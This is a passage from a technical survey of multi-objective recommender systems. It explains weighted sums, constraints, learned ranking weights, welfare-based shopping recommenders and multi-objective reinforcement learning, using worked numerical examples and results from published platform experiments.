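VF_k, or value-faithfulness, is how much more likely the user is to perform the behaviour on the item she values more on reflection. The variance σ_k² measures the error in predicting that behaviour. If a survey answer is three times as faithful as a click but has nine times the variance, it should get only a third of the click's weight. So a platform that predicts survey answers poorly may be right to give them little weight, and better predictions would justify giving them more. When the researchers applied the rule to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, it gave users more value than weights that ignored prediction error. It also reduced misinformation, which it did not target.

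### Constraints and the Pareto frontier

A designer can set a limit on regret instead of weighing it against clicks. If the platform excludes any video with a predicted regret above 0.30, a video over that limit stays out however much weight clicks get. Such a hard constraint suits harms that no amount of engagement should offset. However, a small prediction error can exclude a video by moving it from 0.29 to 0.31. A limit on average regret across many recommendations is less sensitive to individual errors.

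For a whole policy π, with average results f₁(π) and f₂(π), the constrained problem is

maximise f₁(π) subject to f₂(π) ≥ c

where c is the minimum acceptable level of the second objective.

Constraints can also select policies that no weighted sum would. Suppose a service has three policies, which score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on enjoyment and learning. All three are on the Pareto frontier, because moving from any of them to another improves one objective only by worsening the other. With weights of w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the second policy never has the highest total. If the service instead maximizes enjoyment while requiring a learning score of at least 0.3, only the second and third policies qualify, and it selects the second.

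The service can also balance the objectives by alternating between the two extremes. The averages are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle policy on both objectives. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* that a weighted sum can find every Pareto-optimal solution if the frontier is convex (has no inward dents). Allowing mixtures fills in the dents. Even then, equal weights give every mixture of the two extremes the same total, so the designer still needs another rule to choose among them.

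Whether the user should accept such a mixture depends on whether averages describe her welfare. Someone who wants entertainment and learning over a month may be happy to get them on alternate evenings. But if an evening is only as good as the lesser of its two scores, alternating between the extremes is worth 0 every evening, while the middle policy is worth 0.4. Averages can also hide harm, since going to bed on time on Tuesday doesn't undo the effects of watching clips until midnight on Monday. If half the users always get (1, 0) and the rest always get (0, 1), the average across users is still (0.5, 0.5), but no user gets a balance of entertainment and learning.

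Constraints have the same problem. A service that uses the first policy on 70% of evenings and the third on 30% meets an average learning requirement of 0.3, even though most evenings include no learning. A designer who wants some learning every evening has to apply the requirement to each evening.

### Judgement, experiments and gradients

According to Milli, Pierson and Garg, employees usually choose the weights using A/B tests (experiments that randomly assign users to different versions), user surveys and their own judgement. Judgement can go badly wrong, as it did when Facebook introduced emoji reactions and gave them all five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

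Experiments can catch such mistakes, but a platform can't test every combination of weights. Nine weights with three candidate values each give 19,683 combinations, and each might take two weeks to test. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) lists several ways to automate the search, including reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods, which repeatedly vary formulas and select among them.

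Gradient methods adjust the balance while the model is training. Each objective has a loss, and its gradient g_k shows how the loss changes with the model's parameters. One common method finds non-negative weights α_k that add up to one and make the combined gradient

d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

as short as possible. Unless d is zero, a small enough step against it reduces every loss.

For example, suppose the two losses have gradients g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). A plain average gives d = (0.5, 0.5). A small step of size η lowers each loss by about η times the dot product of its gradient with d. That product is 1 for the first objective and 0 for the second, so only the first improves. The shortest combination has weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and gives d = (0.2, 0.6). Both dot products are then 0.4, so both objectives improve equally.

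When d reaches zero, no small change improves every objective at once, which is a necessary condition for being on the Pareto frontier. Jeunen and colleagues cite two recommenders that seek Pareto-efficient solutions, one for e-commerce (Lin and colleagues, 2019) and a personalised one (Xie and colleagues, 2021). Efficiency alone is a weak test of welfare because a policy that maximises clicks and teaches nothing can be Pareto-efficient, so somebody still has to choose a point on the frontier.

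### Learning the weights as a policy

Jeunen and colleagues at the social media company ShareChat automated the choice of weights. Their method treats a set of weights as an action and looks for the one that most improves the company's main long-term goal, or "North Star". They tested it on two short-video platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users.

The existing system combined predictions of nine behaviours, such as likes, shares and ending a session. Staff had chosen its weights by searching for the combination that correlated best with retention, then adjusting it over many rounds of experiments. To collect data for the new method, the researchers randomly varied the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks. They could then estimate the results of a new policy without running it:

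estimated reward = (1/N) Σ [π_new(a) / π_log(a)] r

Here, a is the set of weights a user received, r is the resulting reward, and the fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing those weights divided by the experiment's. If the new policy is three times as likely as the experiment to choose them, the reward counts three times.

Some weights will look good by chance, especially where there are few observations. The method therefore maximises the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate, and it widens the interval when the estimate depends mostly on a few observations.

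Retention was too noisy to use directly as the reward, and its confidence interval included increases of up to 300%. The researchers replaced it with a "learnt reward", a combination of metrics chosen with data from past experiments to detect changes in the North Star more reliably. They then compared the new weights with the existing ones in two 14-day live tests. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the relative change.

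| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (use of the app the next day) | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, which is good evidence that the method can improve on years-old hand-tuning. Retention clearly rose only on Platform B, where each feed had its own weights. Platform A showed no detectable change in retention, even though the reward was meant to track it.

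### The target behind the weights

None of those metrics measures whether users were better off. A retention target brings back the problems that led designers to look beyond engagement, since people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Bakhshi and colleagues found that "worth your time" answers barely help to predict who will return the next day, so a system that learns weights to maximize retention could remove this measure of welfare from the formula, however well it reflected users' judgement.

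More flexible formulas have the same problem. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) replaces fixed weights with a neural network that can balance the predictions differently for each user and situation. But the network is trained on logged purchases, long views, likes and follows, so it learns to combine predictions of behaviour in ways that better match recorded behaviour.

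The policy-learning method would work with a different reward, such as users' answers to a monthly survey about regret. The main obstacle is noise. In the ShareChat experiment, even next-day retention was too noisy with the full sample of 4.5 million users, and if 1% of them answered a survey, there would be only 45,000 answers. A platform would probably have to learn a reward from signals that changed along with survey answers in past experiments. This reward would be a proxy, so the platform would need to keep checking it against new answers. The method would also need training over time to link tonight's ranking to next month's answers.

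### Adding user utility to seller revenue

In online shopping, money offers a common scale for some objectives. In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), of the advertising company Criteo, define welfare as the benefit to the buyer plus the revenue of the seller. If a shopper would pay up to v for a product with price p, then

welfare = (v − p) + p = v

The price cancels out, so the recommender should favour the sales for which buyers would be willing to pay the most.

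To estimate v, the researchers use a random utility model, a standard tool in economics. The shopper knows about only some of the products, and a recommendation adds to them. She chooses the product with the highest utility, v − p plus some random noise, or buys nothing, which has a utility of zero before noise. With a suitable kind of noise, her choice follows the softmax function:

P(buys j) = exp((v_j − p_j)/κ) / Σ_m exp((v_m − p_m)/κ)

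The sum covers every option she knows about, including buying nothing, and κ sets how random her choices are. The model represents users and products as short lists of numbers and fits them to past purchases. Because it includes prices, it can estimate value in money.

Ordinary sales data don't reveal shoppers' true willingness to pay, so the researchers tested the model on simulated shoppers. In one test, 1,000 shoppers chose from 100 products, and each recommender suggested one product to each shopper. The table compares the new model with a similar one trained without prices, and with recommendations based on perfect knowledge of what shoppers wanted.

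| Model | Ranked by | User utility | Seller revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Welfare | 6.78 | 4.96 | 11.74 |
| New model | User utility | 6.59 | 4.08 | 10.67 |
| New model | Revenue | 4.37 | 7.06 | 11.43 |
| Trained without prices | Welfare | 5.97 | 2.62 | 8.59 |
| Perfect knowledge | Welfare | 11.31 | 10.19 | 21.51 |
| Perfect knowledge | User utility | 14.32 | 6.25 | 20.58 |

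When both models ranked by welfare, the new model produced 37% more welfare than the baseline (11.74 against 8.59), and both users and sellers gained. The baseline's welfare was slightly higher, 8.93, when it ranked by revenue. These results show that including prices helps when shoppers behave as the model assumes, but they don't establish that real shoppers behave this way.

The sum can also rise while users become worse off. With perfect knowledge, ranking by welfare instead of user utility raises the total by 0.93 but reduces users' benefit by 3.01, or about a fifth. With the new model, ranking by revenue also produces a higher total than ranking by utility, even though users benefit a third less.

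Suppose a shopper would pay up to $100 for one pair of headphones priced at $95, and up to $90 for another priced at $40. The first pair gives her a surplus of $5 and the seller $95 in revenue, for a total of $100. The second gives her $50 and the seller $40, for a total of $90. A recommender that maximises the total therefore suggests the first pair, which leaves her $45 worse off than the second.

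The best argument for ranking by the sum is that a larger total can be shared. If the seller cut the price of the first pair to $49, the shopper would gain $51, and both she and the seller would do better than with the second pair. Heymann and colleagues suggest combining their recommender with coupons, which could provide such a discount. But the shopper benefits only if she gets it. If she doesn't, a designer who cares about users should give their benefit more weight or set a minimum for it. With a minimum of $20, the recommender would choose the second pair.

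Money is also an imperfect common scale. Richer shoppers can pay more for the same benefit, so their preferences count for more in the sum. Revenue overstates the seller's gain because it doesn't subtract the cost of supplying the product, though the researchers note that profit could replace it. More generally, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that maximising total utility ignores fairness. They want designers to state a social choice function, a rule for trading one party's gains against another's.

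### Who sets the weights

On most platforms, company staff make these trade-offs in private. X now publishes its weights, though it still decides which code changes from outsiders to accept. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays a TechCrunch report in which Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said the company's engineers would consider such changes.

Published weights also change quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's log of the public code, records that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Whether this strengthened the response to unwanted posts depends on which other weight is used for comparison. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" weight fell from about 86 times the size of the like weight to about 79 times. It rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times the size of the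 weight on copying a post's link, which stayed at 20.

Users could also set some of the weights themselves. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the researchers who audited the values in X's feed have built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the values a user states. Epstein, the study's first author, warned that such feeds might do little more than reflect personal tastes.

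Most people will keep the default, so outsiders need to be able to judge it. Platforms could help by stating their weights as exchange rates. In the three-video example, a weight of 20 on clicks ranks the quarrel first. It also means the platform would accept up to 20 more regretted videos for one more click.

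## Training a recommender with multi-objective reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a recommender on the total reward from a series of recommendations, whereas a value model scores each video on its own. Recommending a first guitar lesson can therefore get credit for the user's enjoyment of the tenth. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate total for each objective, then combines the totals.

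### Vector rewards and delayed effects

The formal name for the task is a multi-objective Markov decision process. Stamenković, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*, define it by the states s, actions a and discount factor γ described in the first section, together with:

- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that recommending item a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a), the reward, which is now a vector with one number for each objective
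- ρ₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Training searches for the policy that maximises

E[ f( Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ) ]

where f turns the vector of totals into one number, usually by a weighted sum.

Suppose the two objectives are enjoyment and learning, and a user could spend three evenings on streamed arguments or on guitar lessons. The numbers below are invented.

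| Choice | First evening | Second evening | Third evening | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (10.84, 0) |
| Guitar lessons | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (7.75, 7.75) |

With equal weights of 1, the quarrel scores higher than the lesson on the first evening alone, 4 to 2. Over three evenings, the lessons score higher, 15.5 to 10.84. If the discount factor γ is 0.3, the quarrels again score higher, 5.56 to 4.70. Setting γ is therefore partly a choice about welfare, since it determines how much the user's future counts.

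Reinforcement learning can also use objectives that ordinary gradient-based training can't, because that training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's scores. For example, an objective might give a reward of 1 if the top recommendation is outside the most popular tenth of the catalogue, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the scores almost never changes this reward, so its gradient is nearly always zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm only needs the value of the reward after the recommendation is made.

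### One training step in SMORL

Stamenković and colleagues built a method called SMORL (scalarised multi-objective reinforcement learning) on this definition. It adds extra training signals to an ordinary next-item model to make its recommendations more diverse and novel as well as accurate. For each click in the log, training goes through seven steps:

1. A shared encoder, which is a neural network, turns the user's last ten items into a list of numbers, the state s.
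2. The supervised head, a final layer on top of the encoder, gives every item a probability. Its cross-entropy loss, L_s, measures how well it predicted the item the user clicked next.
3. Three more layers, the Q-heads, estimate that clicked item's Q-values for accuracy, diversity and novelty. A Q-value is the total discounted reward that follows, on average, from recommending an item in a given state.
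4. The algorithm calculates three rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 for a clicked item. The diversity reward is one minus the cosine similarity between the supervised head's top prediction and the last item the user had clicked, so it is higher when the two are less alike. The novelty reward is 1 if the top prediction is outside the most popular 10% of items, and 0 otherwise.
5. The encoder processes the session again with the new click included. The algorithm finds the item with the highest weighted sum of Q-values in this next state, and a second copy of the network supplies that item's Q-values, Q′.
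6. The algorithm combines the two losses:

   L = L_s + α [w · (r + γQ′ − Q)]²

Here, w contains the weights on the three objectives, and α sets the strength of the reinforcement learning part. The algorithm then adjusts the encoder and the heads to reduce L. At each step, it randomly chooses which copy of the network to train and which one supplies Q′.

After training, only the supervised head makes recommendations. The Q-heads affect them indirectly, by changing the encoder that all the heads share.

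We can calculate one update with the five videos from the first section. The supervised head gives the prank clip a probability of 0.40 and the news summary 0.20. The user plays the news summary, so L_s is again 1.61. The top prediction is the prank clip, which is popular and has a similarity of 0.8 to the video she played before. The rewards are therefore 1, 0.2 and 0. Suppose γ is 0.5, as in the experiments, and α and all three weights are 1. Suppose also that the network's current estimates are as follows.

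| | Accuracy | Diversity | Novelty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Discounted future value, 0.5 × Q′ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Target | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Current Q for the news summary | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Error | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The reinforcement learning loss is 0.7² = 0.49, and the combined loss is 1.61 + 0.49 = 2.10. The gradient of the reinforcement learning loss with respect to each Q-value is −2 × 0.7 = −1.4. If we could adjust the Q-values directly with a step size of 0.1, all three would rise by 0.14. The novelty estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.54, away from its target of 0.2. This loss depends only on the error in the weighted total, so it can push a single objective's estimate in the wrong direction.

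### What SMORL improved

Stamenković and colleagues added SMORL to four next-item models and tested them on logs from two online shops. The table shows the results for one of these models, SASRec, on the RetailRocket data. The accuracy-only method has a single Q-head that rewards clicks. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one top-ten list, and repeats are items that reappear in the lists during a session.

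| Training method | Hit ratio at 10 | Coverage at 10 | Coverage of less popular items | Repeats per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.3085 | 0.6300 | 0.5899 | 32.3 |
| With accuracy-only reinforcement learning | 0.3302 | 0.5490 | 0.5001 | 32.2 |
| With SMORL | 0.3521 | 0.6672 | 0.6311 | 26.7 |

Rewarding clicks alone made the model more accurate but shrank the range of products it recommended by 13%, while SMORL improved every measure. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. SMORL beat supervised training on both hit ratio and coverage in all eight combinations of model and dataset, though the gain in accuracy was sometimes small. On the other shop's data, SASRec's hit ratio rose only from 0.4257 to 0.4315.

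The results are weak evidence about welfare. Accuracy still means matching the next logged click, and the study didn't ask users anything. Coverage is calculated across all users' lists together, so it can rise without any one user's list becoming more varied. With γ at 0.5, a reward five clicks later counts for 3% of its value, so the method gives little weight to anything beyond a short session.

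The algorithm also computes the diversity and novelty rewards from the model's top prediction but uses them to update the Q-values of the item in the log. In the example, the news summary got a novelty reward of 0 because the prank clip, the model's top prediction, was popular. If the user had played an obscure documentary instead, its novelty reward would also have been 0. The Q-heads therefore don't directly learn which of two items is more novel. The extra rewards may help mainly by changing what the encoder represents, but the experiments don't show why coverage improved.

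### Learning from another policy's log

Most recommenders learn from logs that an older policy produced, rather than from the results of their own choices, because companies rarely let a half-trained system experiment on their users. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem at YouTube. Its algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed it. If the algorithm uses an old log without correction, it mostly reinforces whatever the old system showed often.

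The correction multiplies each logged session by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of making the recommendation, π, divided by the old policy's, β. Jeunen and colleagues used the same ratio to evaluate sets of ranking weights. If the old policy showed the guitar lesson in 1% of sessions and the new one would show it in 50%, each logged session with the lesson counts 50 times.

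This gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose one viewer in ten gets a reward of 10 from the lesson and the rest get nothing, so the average reward is 1 and the lesson should contribute 0.5 to the new policy's expected reward. A log of 1,000 sessions contains about ten with the lesson. There is a 35% chance that none of those ten viewers benefited, which makes the estimated contribution zero, and a 26% chance that two or more did, which makes it at least twice the true value.

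The problem gets worse over a sequence because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten recommendations, the sequence gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the weight for the current recommendation, which introduces some bias but greatly reduces the variance. They also had to estimate β with a second model, because YouTube's logs mixed recommendations from several systems and did not include their probabilities.

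Another remedy is to cap the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Chen and colleagues' live tests on YouTube, in which raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. The standard correction increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53% but had no significant effect on viewing time. A version that accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. However, lowering the guitar lesson's weight from 50 to a cap of 20 would remove 60% of its estimated contribution. Caps tend to understate the value of items that the old system rarely showed, which may include the ones a welfare objective would favour.

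Some remedies reduce the variance without adding bias. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the best constant to subtract from every reward before weighting. If all rewards are close to 1, most of the noise comes from the weights. Subtracting 1 before weighting and adding it back afterwards removes much of that noise.

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) used importance weights for up to ten recommendations in a row and capped the product of the weights at a low 0.5. They trained on a public music dataset with five billion interactions. A track earned a reward of 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 for the share the user listened to. Sessions under the old system averaged a total reward of 0.59. Importance weighting alone gave an estimate of 1.47 for the new policy, an implausible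 150% increase. Combining the weights with a model of users' responses gave 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a model trained to predict the next track. The difference between 1.47 and 0.63 shows how much an evaluation from logs can depend on the estimator. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that offline tests can't replace live ones.

### Why untested items look too good

Importance weights cannot be used to estimate the value of items that the old policy never showed, because the log contains no data on them to reweight. Q-learning, which SMORL uses, predicts a value for every item in every state, including items that were never shown. It then bases its targets on the item with the highest predicted value, and that prediction tends to be too high.

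Suppose 1,000 untested items all have a true value of 1, and the model's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will be about 1.65 on average. A system that learns only from a log can't correct this estimate by trying the item and observing its true value. The error also spreads, because the inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous item. Using one network to choose the item and another to value it, as SMORL does, reduces this overestimation, but both networks can make the same mistake about an item that neither has data on.

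*Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) adds items the user did not interact with to the training data as negative examples, so the model learns to contrast them with the items people clicked. In most of its tests, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of negative examples increased. The drawback for welfare is that this can worsen exposure bias, because some of those items never appeared on the user's screen. Small randomised trials are a better source of information, though some users get worse recommendations during the trials.

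### Multiplying engagement by satisfaction

Of the large live tests covered here, the one in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) came closest to rewarding welfare. The researchers, at Google, extended the YouTube method and tested it on a commercial platform that they do not name. The platform asked users to rate a recently viewed item from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as satisfied. Among more than two million rated items, those that users had watched or read to the same extent often had very different ratings, so behaviour alone was not enough to measure satisfaction.

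People answered only about 2% of the surveys, so the researchers added a second head to the recommender to predict how likely people were to say they were satisfied with each item they consumed. This head uses the recommender's descriptions of users and items but can't alter them, so the scarce survey data can't distort the main model. Because most answers were favourable, the researchers gave unfavourable ones more weight in training and then recalibrated the predictions.

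The reward multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction, p:

reward = engagement × p if p > 0.75, and 0 otherwise

If a user watches a quarrel for 20 minutes with p = 0.70 and a guitar lesson for 15 minutes with p = 0.90, simple multiplication gives the quarrel a higher reward than the lesson, 14 versus 13.5. With the threshold, the quarrel's reward is zero. In the live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, whereas the threshold version did both.

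The test ran for over a month and compared this reward with one based only on engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Engagement that a separate model classed as satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement it classed as unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The changes are small, partly because the researchers altered only one of several systems that propose candidates for the final ranking. But they are all in the same direction, including changes in signals the model had not used in training, such as dismissals. That makes it less likely that the recommender had merely learned to exploit errors in its own satisfaction predictions.

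The reward still favours long sessions, because every clip in the long evening could pass the threshold and add to the total. A short answer that solves the user's problem in ten seconds adds little, however satisfied she is.

### Watch time with constraints at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used several objectives to keep watch time from crowding out other responses. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, state the task as a constrained Markov decision process:

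maximise total watch time, subject to minimum totals of likes, shares and other interactions

In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates the future reward from each state, and training adjusts the policy, called the actor, towards actions that do better than that estimate. Cai and colleagues use a separate critic for each response, because every view produces some watch time while a like or share may not occur for dozens of views. In an evaluation on logged data, a method with a single critic raised the estimated rate of "hate" responses by 28% compared with imitating the log. Giving the same method separate critics lowered it by 8%.

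Training has two stages. The first learns a policy that maximises interactions. The second learns a policy for watch time that stays close to the first. With one interaction policy, the solution is

π(a | s) ∝ π_int(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / λ)

Here, A is how much more watch time a video brings than average, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy shows a guitar lesson 80% of the time and a quarrel 20% of the time, and A is 0 for the lesson and 1 for the quarrel. The final policy shows the quarrel 40% of the time if λ is 1 and 65% of the time if λ is 0.5.

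The researchers compared three methods with Kuaishou's existing supervised ranker in a live test.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method increased watch time the most and kept most of the gain in shares, but comments fell. Staying close to another policy is a soft constraint and doesn't guarantee any particular minimum. The metrics also come from a single day, which is too short to detect most long-term effects.

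More importantly, every quantity in the table is a form of engagement. In the evaluation on logged data, another algorithm cut "hate" responses by 57% but also reduced watch time by 7.4%. The researchers rejected it because watch time was their main goal. A designer with a welfare objective might have investigated it further. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), found that the best discount factors in live tests were 0.95 for watch time and 0 for interactions, so the system optimized only watch time over the long term.

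### Rewarding a quick return

A second Kuaishou project used retention itself as the reward. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. At each request, the policy sets eight weights in the value model, and the platform shows the six videos with the highest scores.

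The return time is known only after the session ends, so the method must divide credit among many requests. It applies no discount within a session and a discount factor of 0.95 between sessions. If it discounted at every request instead, later visits would count less with each request. For a user who stays away for 10 hours and then for 20, the discounted total is 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29 hours, where lower is better.

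Return times are also noisy and depend on people's habits. The researchers divide each return time by a predicted one, so a user expected back in about 10 hours who returns in 5 gets the same score as one expected in 40 who returns in 20. They train separate policies for heavy and light users, and they add watch time and interactions to the reward because these signals arrive immediately.

The live test compared the policy with a standard automated search for ranking weights. After 100 days, users opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. These differences were statistically significant by Kuaishou's thresholds, and the length of the test makes them more convincing than most results in the field.

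These are effects on habit, however, and no survey accompanied them. The reward is higher when a user returns sooner, whatever the reason. The policy would therefore earn less if our user stayed away for a week to practise the guitar than if she opened the app again at breakfast after the long evening.

### A paired recommender against excessive use

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis et al., 2026) includes a penalty for excessive use in the recommender's reward. The recommender has two modules. PutIn gets +1 when a user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. PutOut gets +1 when the user avoids the content and −1 when use becomes prolonged. In the paired version, each interaction updates both modules, so each also learns from the other's results.

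The users are simulated. Like the users in Kleinberg's model, each has two ways of deciding:

Q = β Q_plan + (1 − β) Q_habit

A user with a high β mostly plans ahead, and one with a low β mostly acts on habit. The habits form through use, unlike in Kleinberg's model. A brief visit to the platform has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and a long visit can have bad after-effects.

The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and compared the design with a recommender made of two PutIn modules. When most content was addictive, the engagement-maximising recommender led most users into addiction-like behaviour, in which they kept choosing short-term rewards. Adding PutOut reduced this, but many users eventually left the platform altogether. Slowing PutIn's learning helped, but paired training did more to sustain a balance between social media and healthy activities.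 The result held with 16 content options instead of 4.

The paper reports these results in words, without effect sizes, and no real users took part. The simulation also takes as given when a long session harms someone, which a platform would have to find out. An accurate PutOut module would need data such as regret surveys or users' own time limits. Without such data, it would discourage watching a two-hour documentary as much as watching two hours of clips.

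### Rewards for generative recommenders

Many new recommenders generate a list item by item, much as a language model generates words, and some are language models. Designers can train them with several rewards, but a new recommender whose reward comes from an existing ranking model inherits that model's objective. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, one of the best-known generative systems, is trained this way and so learns to match the ranking model's rankings without optimising long-term results.

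Several systems from 2026 still reward clicks. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates personalised videos. Its main reward is for clicks and conversions (such as purchases), but the videos must also meet minimum standards for quality and for matching the user's interests. These standards can rule out bad videos, but the system still selects for the most clicks among the rest. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a language model to suggest what a user might ask next. The model is rewarded for predicted clicks, for covering the different things the user might want, and for passing every item on a checklist judged by another language model. The checklist makes it harder to earn a high reward through superficial patterns.

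*HGenPush* (2026) describes a push notification system whose reward increases with users' activity after they click and falls when they dislike a video. According to the paper, training on clicks alone leads to clickbait. The system's reward should filter out misleading notifications, but it would still be high for a notification that leads someone to watch clips all evening.

Netflix chose a simpler method than full reinforcement learning for its language-model ranker because it is cheaper and more stable. *GenRec* (2026) uses separate models to estimate how much each logged choice contributes to long-term satisfaction, then multiplies the ordinary ranking loss by that estimate. If a finished documentary has a weight of 2 and an abandoned show has 0.2, the same prediction error counts ten times as much for the documentary. The ranker still learns to imitate the log, with more weight on the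 better choices, so training doesn't directly reward a good recommendation that nobody has tried. Whether the method serves users' welfare depends on the models that estimate satisfaction.

Other designs can accept a welfare objective if someone supplies one. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) changes the objectives' weights while the system builds a list, without retraining. If a list of ten should include three educational videos and the first five include none, the weight on education rises for the remaining places. *MORL-A2C* (2026) re-ranks food recommendations with a reward that includes healthiness. Health is a plausible item on an objective list of welfare, and it is easier to measure than the benefit of a video.

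### Which systems reward welfare

A reward's name does not reliably indicate what it measures. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) weights plays, likes and shares in its reward by how strongly each is related to the time users later spend in the app, so what it calls "satisfaction" is future engagement. The table classifies the main systems by what their rewards measure.

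| System | Setting | Reward | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMORL, by Stamenković and colleagues | Shopping logs | Clicks, diversity, novelty | Engagement with a wider range of items |
| Chen and colleagues | Live on YouTube | Behaviour such as clicks and watch time | Engagement |
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | Live on a Google platform | Engagement × predicted survey answer | Engagement that users rate as satisfying |
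| Cai and colleagues, constrained method | Live on Kuaishou | Watch time and interactions | Engagement |
| Cai and colleagues, retention method | Live on Kuaishou | Short time to return, watch time, interactions | Retention and engagement |
| Livella and colleagues | Simulation | Accepted content, avoidance of long use | Moderate use, assumed to be good for users |
| *HGenPush* | Push notifications | Activity after a click, with a penalty for dislikes | Engagement with less clickbait |
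| *GenRec* | Netflix | Modelled long-term satisfaction | Welfare only if the models capture it |
| *MORL-A2C* | Food recommendations | Several objectives, including healthiness | One part of welfare |

Only the Google system used users' own judgements in a live test, and those judgements were about single items. Kuaishou's retention method suggests a way to learn from judgements of a whole evening, because it can use a reward that arrives hours after a session. A platform could use this method but replace the return time with the user's answer the next day to whether she had spent the evening well. Like Google, it would need a model to fill in missing answers, and it would have to survey people who had stopped using the app as well as those who came back. A long evening that the user regretted would then lower the reward, even if she had given every clip four stars.

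## Adding diversity to the objective

A value model scores each video on its own, so it can fill a list with near-copies of whatever scores highest. If a guitar lesson comes first, nine more guitar lessons may follow, although the tenth adds much less than the first. Designers who want to prevent this add diversity to the objective, but they use the word for at least four things:

- variety, or how much the items in one list differ from each other
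- coverage, or how much of the catalogue reaches any user at all
- novelty, or how much the items differ from what this user has already seen
- viewpoint diversity, or the range of opinions and people in a list, which matters mostly for news

### Variety, coverage and novelty

Let S_ij be the similarity between items i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Simple formulas for the first three are

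variety = average of (1 − S_ij) over all pairs of items in the list

coverage = items shown to at least one user / items in the catalogue

novelty = average of (1 − S_ih) over every item i in the list and every item h in the user's history

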